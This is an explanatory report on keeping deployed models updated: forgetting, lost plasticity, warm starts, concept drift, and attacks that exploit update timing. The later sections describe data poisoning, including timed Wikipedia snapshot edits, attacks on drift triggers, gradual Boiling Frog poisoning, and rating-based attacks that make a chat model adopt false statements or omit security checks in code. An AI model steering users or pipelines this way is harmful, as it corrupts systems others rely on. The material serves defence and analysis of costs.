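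In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain why fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Their example is a small network that has to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counts as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. Fine-tuning may force the network to answer 8 where it would have answered 4, while reinforcement learning rewards the 4 and changes little. The researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the new model's answers on the new task differed from the old model's. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in language models. No measure of how much the weights had changed explained more than 58% in the small network. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on the correct answers closest to its existing ones, it forgot even less than with reinforcement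 learning.

An operator can compute this distance on the new data before each release, without testing every old skill. But Chen and colleagues found cases where the distance didn't predict forgetting, so the check is incomplete.

These results support short update cycles when a model learns from reactions to its own answers. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, but more when all the answers came from the original model. Feedback a few hours old, as in Cursor's live training, is therefore probably recent enough to keep forgetting low. But the experiments used models of up to eight billion weights, trained on one task at a time with answers a program could check, so hundreds of updates on noisy ratings could have different effects.

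### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a network on thousands of equally hard tasks in a row. In each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures of two kinds of thing, such as cats and houses, and then had to tell new pictures of them apart. It got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear model or worse.

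In a second test, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object, five at a time. It kept training on all the earlier kinds, so a lack of old data could not explain a decline. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but it started to fall behind after 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

Some units in these networks, the small components that pass signals on, stopped responding to any input, and others became near copies of one another. The weights also grew, which tends to slow learning. In a test with handwritten digits, the network lost plasticity even when the task changed only once every million examples.

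The number of updates alone is a poor guide to when this will happen. A recommender that updates every ten minutes reaches 2,000 updates in two weeks, but the change from one update to the next is far smaller than a switch from cats and houses to stop signs and school buses. An operator could instead track the share of dead units and trigger a full retraining when it gets too high. That would miss some cases, because dropout, a common training technique, made plasticity worse without affecting these measures.

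Dohare and colleagues fixed the loss of plasticity in the 100-object test by occasionally resetting the least-used units to random values, about one every 200 steps in the last layer. *Weight decay*, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, also helped in many tests. But Luo and colleagues found that weight decay made models forget old knowledge sooner, so a remedy for lost plasticity can worsen forgetting.

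Language models can also run out of spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on 20 tokens per weight, and it could then improve its Spanish without losing English. After 17,000 tokens per weight, it could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Operators often prefer small models trained for a long time because they are cheap to run, but those models may be the hardest to keep updating.

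### Continuing from old weights or starting afresh

An operator who keeps all the old data can still lose accuracy by continuing training from the old weights, which is called a *warm start*. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained one image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and trained another on all of it from random weights. Both fitted the training pictures perfectly, but on pictures they had not seen, the warm-started classifier got 74.4% right and the other got 78.0%. The gap was larger when training pictures were added 1,000 at a time. Warm-starting a simple linear classifier lowered its accuracy by only half a percentage point.

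In warm-started networks, unfamiliar examples produced much larger gradients than familiar ones, so the two halves of the data had very unequal influence. Ash and Adams restored the balance by multiplying all the old weights by a number below one and adding a little noise. With a factor of 0.6, this matched the accuracy of starting afresh and took less training time. In Dohare and colleagues' longer test, the same method reduced the loss of plasticity but didn't eliminate it.

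Warm starts do better in other settings. Ash and Adams found that starting from old weights often helps when there is little new data. *TiC-LM* (2025) tested continued training of language models on 114 successive web snapshots. With some old data mixed in and a suitable learning rate, continued training was competitive with retraining from scratch every two years and took 2.6 times less computation. Without the old data, the models forgot a significant amount about older pages.

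### What the remedies cost

*Replay* means mixing old examples into the new training data, as in the delivery example. If half of the examples are old, each update takes about twice the computation, and if a tenth are old, about 11% more. Marek and colleagues found that replay also allows a higher learning rate without much forgetting, which saves some of that computation. *When to Review* (2026) uses a method from flashcards to choose which old examples to replay, so that those the model predicts badly return sooner.

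An operator who no longer has the old data can have the model generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues prompted a language model with only the start-of-text marker, and it produced passages resembling its original training data. Keeping the model's predictions on these passages fixed while it learned a new programming language almost eliminated forgetting. Ordinary training on another model's data instead made forgetting worse. *CapTrack* (2026) likewise found that adding general data did not reliably help.

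Other remedies limit how far the new model can move from the old one. Penalizing changes in answers requires running the old model on the same examples, which adds about a third to the computation, because a training step takes roughly three times as much computation as producing outputs. Penalizing changes in the weights requires almost nothing extra except memory for a second copy of the weights. Luo and colleagues found that penalizing weight changes delayed or prevented the loss of old knowledge, though Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to limit changes in answers.

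Operators can also keep the old weights fixed and train a small added module, such as the low-rank corrections that some recommenders use. In Öncel and colleagues' tests, a large enough module learned as much as full training. Using the module saved memory but not time, and the operator could undo the update by removing it. This method doesn't guarantee less forgetting, because the module still changes the model's answers. In one of Marek and colleagues' tests, such a module learned less than full training and forgot more.

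Retraining from scratch on all the data avoids the problems of old weights but takes more computation as data accumulate. Suppose the shop starts with no data, collects one equal-sized batch a week, and makes one pass over the data in each training run. If a pass over one batch takes one unit of computation, training only on each new batch takes 52 units a year. Retraining from scratch every week takes 1 + 2 + … + 52 = 1,378 units, 26.5 times as much. Replacing every 13th weekly update with a full retraining takes 178 units, 3.4 times as much as training only on new batches.

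### When an old pattern returns

A shop's recommender that adapts to summer may forget what people buy in winter. The shop could save the winter model and put it back into service in November instead of retraining the recommender every autumn. *Learning under Concept Drift* notes that reusing old models this way can save a lot of retraining.

*Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) describes a method that automatically reuses earlier models. When a detector finds drift, the method saves the current model and searches the stored ones for a better match to the new data. It also trains a new model alongside the reused one and, at the next drift, keeps whichever is more accurate. Switching to a stored model requires no training, which removes much of the pipeline latency. If readers want business news on weekdays and sport at weekends, the operator can switch models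 by calendar instead of using a detector.

Stored models also take up space, and *AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (2025) describes choosing which to keep as a trade-off between memory and accuracy in recognising old patterns. A model from last winter also has not been trained on products launched since. One solution, proposed in *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse* (2018), is to combine several old models and give more weight to those that fit the latest data. Another is to replay last winter's clicks while training on this autumn's.

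Some models can switch between patterns without any change to their weights. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) uses a fixed model for tabular data that takes labelled examples as part of its input. The method stores a set of examples for each past pattern and gives more influence to the sets that best predict the latest batch. On 29 real data streams, it had the highest average accuracy of all methods tested, and it did better than using only the most recent examples on 24 of those streams.

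## Can an attacker exploit the timing of updates?

Feedback can be deliberately false, as well as accidentally late, noisy or unrepresentative. Suppose an attacker can send the online shop clicks and ratings and choose when to send them, but can't reach the training system, the stored data or the weights. The attacker might be a tent seller who wants a better place on the home page, or a competitor who wants to make the recommender worse. Security researchers call adding false examples to training data *poisoning*.

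Operators delete false feedback when they find it, so an attacker needs it to still be there when the system collects data for retraining. How hard that is depends on the rule for when updates happen.

### Schedules with a known collection time

Suppose the shop's fraud checks delete fake clicks six hours after they arrive, and the shop collects its training data every night at 2:00. Fake clicks from a seller who doesn't know the schedule have a 25% chance of still being there at 2:00. A seller who knows it can send them at 1:00 and succeed every time. If the shop collects data only once a week, the uninformed seller's chance falls to 3.6%, but the informed seller still always succeeds. Knowing the schedule therefore helps an attacker more when updates are rare.

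Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured this weakness in Wikipedia, a common source of training data for language models. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which are fixed copies of the whole encyclopedia. A false edit that is live when its page is copied stays in the snapshot. At the time, Wikipedia's operator, Wikimedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when a given article would be copied, in most cases to within about half an hour.

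Carlini and colleagues combined these predictions with 18 months of records on how quickly editors revert bad edits, and estimated that an attacker could have got false text into the snapshot versions of 6.5% of English articles. Among 35 other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were easier targets than English, mainly because copying a smaller encyclopedia takes less time and is easier to predict. The estimate uses cautious timing assumptions but ignores bans and limits on editing, which would stop anyone from changing that many pages. An attacker wouldn't need to change so many, since some earlier poisoning attacks had worked with 0.01% of the training data. The researchers made no edits themselves and knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind.

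Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The snapshots have since changed, apparently for other reasons, as Wikimedia didn't mention security. In January 2026, it dropped the mid-month run and began publishing files from a new process, which it recommended as more stable (Wikimedia, 2026). The new files draw on an internal table of current pages that Wikimedia refreshes daily (Wikimedia, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). An attacker now has fewer snapshots to target, but a false edit that gets into one stays in the latest version for a month. The change may also have made it harder to predict when a given page is copied, but Wikimedia had no plan to retire the older job that copies current articles.

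### Triggers that an attacker can fire or avoid

Event-triggered retraining has no fixed schedule for an attacker to learn, but an attacker who can influence the measurement that triggers it can choose when it happens. For example, if a shop retrains its model when its click rate falls from 4% to 3.8%, an attacker can trigger retraining by adding about 5% to the traffic with fake visitors who never click.

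*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes the harm such false drift can do. When the data is stable, it forces an unnecessary update, which uses computation and may make the model worse. During a real change, false examples that contradict the change slow or cancel the model's adaptation. If experts label only the examples that look new, false drift also wastes their time, even when they recognise it as false. Isolated false examples usually won't trigger a detector, though they can still spoil the training. To trigger one, an attacker needs a coherent set of examples, which requires knowing the real data well.

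Ordinary drift detectors are easy to fool in this way because they measure how much the data have changed, not what the new data contain. Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector that learns the structure of normal data and limits the influence of corrupted examples, and report that it was highly robust in their experiments. However, Korycki and Krawczyk assume that false examples will be a small part of the stream and come in bursts, a pattern that a patient attacker could avoid.

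Provoked updates also use up the update budget. In Dasari's simulations, a badly set trigger used up its whole budget before the drift came, and an attacker could cause the same failure deliberately. The rule that combines a schedule with a trigger limits the damage. With a minimum interval of two days and a budget that grows by one update a week up to four, constant false alarms use up the saved updates in eight days. The shop can still update once a week after that, so the response to a real change may take up to seven days instead of two.

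A false alarm can do more harm by changing the training data than by using up the retraining budget. Suppose fake clicks make up 5% of the last three days' clicks, and the shop normally trains on 60 days of equal traffic. Fake clicks are then 0.25% of the training data. If the shop reacts to an alarm by discarding everything older than three days, as is recommended with some detectors, the share rises to 5%. The shop can prevent this by keeping the older data until someone confirms the change, but if the change is real, the new model will reflect it less fully.

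An attacker may instead want to avoid setting off the trigger. If the shop resets its normal click rate after every update, a competitor can push the rate down by 0.1 points between updates and never cross the 0.2-point limit. After ten updates, the rate is 3% instead of 4%. A second trigger that compares the rate with a fixed value from months ago would have fired early on, though it would also fire for lasting changes that retraining can't reverse.

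Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved that detectors that compare two windows of data can't detect some changes, however much data they have. For example, a detector that compares the last seven days with the seven before can't detect a pattern that repeats every seven days, because both windows contain one full cycle. In tests on artificial data, a detector with a reference window of 100 examples missed a repeating pattern that the same detector caught with a window of 150. Running several detectors with different windows helps, because a change then has to evade all of them. This limitation can also be useful for filtering out expected patterns. On data from a water network, a detector with one-week windows didn't register the difference between weekdays and weekends and mainly picked out a leak.

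These are proofs and simulations in which the researchers controlled the whole stream. An attacker with a few hundred accounts among millions of visitors would find it much harder to shape the data so exactly. Attacks on the models themselves are not a reliable guide to attacks on update timing either. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) points out that malware drift detectors have a different purpose from malware classifiers and use different techniques.

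### Poisoning a little at a time

Slow poisoning also works when retraining follows a schedule. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that monitors a large computer network for floods of traffic meant to knock a victim offline. The detector learns how traffic on the network's links normally varies and raises an alarm when a measurement doesn't fit that pattern. Operators typically retrain it every week, after removing any measurements it flagged.

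The attacker first sends harmless extra traffic along the route of the planned flood, so that large swings there come to look normal. Doing this all at once may set off the detector. In the gradual version, which the researchers named Boiling Frog, the extra traffic starts small and grows every week. Each retrained model accepts slightly more than the last, so removing flagged measurements doesn't help. The gradual attack hid later floods as effectively as the sudden one, and it needed far less extra traffic but took more weeks. In preliminary tests by the same researchers a year earlier, increasing the volume by 5% a week for three weeks gave a flood a 50% chance of escaping detection, compared with 4% when the training data was clean.

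More frequent retraining probably makes this attack faster. If each new model trained only on data collected since the previous update and extended the limit by the same amount, an attack that takes three weeks with weekly retraining would take three days with nightly retraining.

The same paper's defence changes the statistics instead of the timing. The original detector relies on variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. The new one uses a median-based measure of spread, which extreme values barely affect, and a better-fitting alarm limit. In tests on recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network, poisoning had little effect on the new detector, and without poisoning it did about as well as the original. However, robust statistics respond more slowly to real changes, because the first signs of a real change can look the same as an attack. If traffic has been steady,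 a seven-day median barely moves after a sudden shift until the shift has lasted three and a half days.

Attackers have a reason to be this patient. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, who study detectors that protect industrial plants, note that it is hard to do serious physical damage while evading a neural network trained on clean data. Corrupting the training data first may be easier.

### Models that learn from every example

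Under continuous updating, an attacker doesn't need to guess when data will be collected or set off a retraining trigger. Each false example affects the model as soon as it arrives, often before anyone could have checked it, but it changes the model only slightly.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* calculates how far an attacker can shift a very simple anomaly detector. The detector keeps a running centre of the data and accepts only observations within a distance r of it. In a simplified version, each accepted observation moves the centre 1/n of the way towards that observation. An attacker who supplies all the observations can place each one at distance r and so move the centre by r/n every time, indefinitely.

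If honest observations keep arriving at the original centre, they pull it back. When a share s of the observations is false, the two forces balance at a distance of

r × s/(1 − s)

With 5% false observations, the centre moves by about 5% of r and stays there. With 20%, it moves by 25% of r. With 50%, it moves by r, and the detector begins to reject the honest observations.

The constant n doesn't appear in this formula, so a slower learner ends up equally far off if the attack goes on long enough, but n matters a great deal in a short burst. At four in the morning, when the shop has hardly any real visitors, 200 false observations in a row move the centre by a fifth of r if n is 1,000, but only a fiftieth if n is 10,000. An operator who wants the model to follow the last hour's tastes has to either accept more risk from bursts or give less weight to feedback from quiet hours.

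### Changing a language model through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can get false statements into the training data of a chat assistant that learns from ratings, even though the model writes the answers. The user prompts the model so that it makes a false statement in some of its replies, then gives a thumbs up only to those.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with seven billion weights on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from a simulated attacker. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over the correct one 5% of the time. After training, it did so up to 65% of the time. For a false headline about financial markets, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge showed no meaningful change, so a release gate that relied on such a test would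 have let the model through.

The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It never used the false animal or the false headline in its answers in tests with up to 5,000 ratings, even when the attacker supplied 40% of them. With 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Worryingly, the attack did work on code. It rewarded programs that skip a security check when they connect to a website, and with only 200 false ratings the model left out the check in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. They call the results with DPO, another common training method, comparable, but the rates are far lower, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

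Researchers still disagree about how much honest feedback dilutes an attack. With the false headline, Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of false ratings, and 100 of them still had a strong effect among 10,000 honest ones. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* tested a different attack, which used poisoned answers instead of ratings, and found that the share of poisoned examples seemed to matter rather than their number. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with twice as many of each.

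If the effect of false ratings depends on their share of the batch, it also depends on the length of the update cycle. The shop assistant receives 200 ratings a day, so a hundred false ones sent together would make up 70% of a five-hour batch but only 7% of a week's ratings. The same hundred would be a negligible share for a service that collects tens of millions of reactions per cycle, though neither study tested anything close to that scale.

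These experiments all took place in laboratories, on open models and without the filters that a commercial service might use. None of these studies documents an attacker changing a deployed model through the timing of its updates. Carlini and colleagues searched two large image collections for traces of a related attack, in which someone buys an expired web address and replaces its pictures, and found none. Elements of such an attack do already exist, though, since people vandalise Wikipedia every day and some social media users deliberately steer their own feeds.

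### What the defences cost in lag

The most direct defence is to delay training on feedback so that moderators or fraud checks have time to find false feedback. Carlini and colleagues' records of reverted edits on the English Wikipedia give a rough idea of how long the delay should be.

| Time since the edit | Share of reversions already made |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 65% |
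| 1 hour | about 68% |
| 1 day | 90% |

The first five minutes of a hold catch half of the bad edits, while the last 23 hours of a one-day hold catch only another fifth. In the random-walk model, a hold of L days adds L to the mean squared error, just as pipeline latency does. A one-day hold therefore raises the error from 7 to 8 for a fortnightly schedule and from 0.5 to 1.5 for a nightly one. With the same hold, a recommender that updates every ten minutes would lose most of the benefit of updating so often. A hold is also useless unless something checks the feedback in the meantime, and nobody reads clicks the way volunteers read Wikipedia edits.

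The shop can use fresh ratings to decide whether to roll back the model, where a false alarm does little harm, and train only on ratings that are a day old.

A cap on how much feedback counts from each account adds no lag. If the shop counts one rating per account per week, an attacker needs 100 accounts, or almost two years with one account, to get 100 false ratings counted. Counting each visitor only once in the click rate also makes a trigger harder to fire. The cap discards some honest feedback from the most active users, and it fails if accounts are easy to create, so the shop needs to check that accounts belong to real customers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* similarly concludes that websites that rank language models by users' votes are open to manipulation if they lack protection against bots.

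A trusted test set consists of cases that the shop's staff have chosen and labelled, and that outside feedback cannot alter. It delays each release only by the time the test takes. It works well against slow poisoning because it doesn't change when the model is retrained. But it detects only the problems its cases cover, and staff have to refresh it as the world changes, or up-to-date models will start to fail it. The shop can also use it to check an alarm before retraining. If the click rate has fallen but staff look at a few hundred recent visits and find that the recommendations still suit real customers, the cause probably lies elsewhere. That check might take a day, which is reasonable if updates are expensive and false alarms are common.

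Rate limits cap the damage even if the operator cannot identify the attacker. The operator can limit how often the model is updated, how much one update may change it, or how much of the training data may come from the last day. These limits slow the response to a real, sudden change in user feedback just as much.

Finally, the operator can make the collection time unpredictable. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them, given that editors take two and a half hours on average to revert vandalism. This assumes the attacker doesn't put the false text back from a new account.

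For a model, random timing means random intervals between updates. In the random-walk model, the mean squared error is

(average of T²) / (2 × average of T)

where T is the interval. Any variation in T costs something. Varying each interval evenly by up to 50% in either direction raises the error by only 8%. Exponentially distributed intervals, for which an update is equally likely at every moment, double it.

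The expensive version does buy something. Suppose again that fake clicks last six hours, the average interval is 24 hours, and the seller can tell from the recommendations when the last update happened. These are the seller's best chances of having the fake clicks in place at collection:

| Interval between updates | Error compared with a fixed schedule | Time chosen in advance | Seller watches and waits |
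|---|---|---|---|
| Always 24 hours | same | 100% | 100% |
| Anywhere from 12 to 36 hours | 8% higher | 25% | 100%, in one interval out of four |
| 12 hours plus an exponential wait averaging 12 | 25% higher | 39% | 39% |
| Exponential, averaging 24 hours | 100% higher | 22% | 22% |

If updates come 12 to 36 hours apart, a patient seller can wait for a night when 30 hours have passed without one, knowing that the next must come within six hours. The third rule removes that certainty but increases error by a quarter. This looks like the best trade-off for a shop that expects sellers to watch it closely. A shop with no reason to expect this can choose the second rule.

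Randomizing update times helps only against false feedback that someone will eventually delete. If nobody detects a seller's fake clicks, the seller doesn't need to time them around an update.
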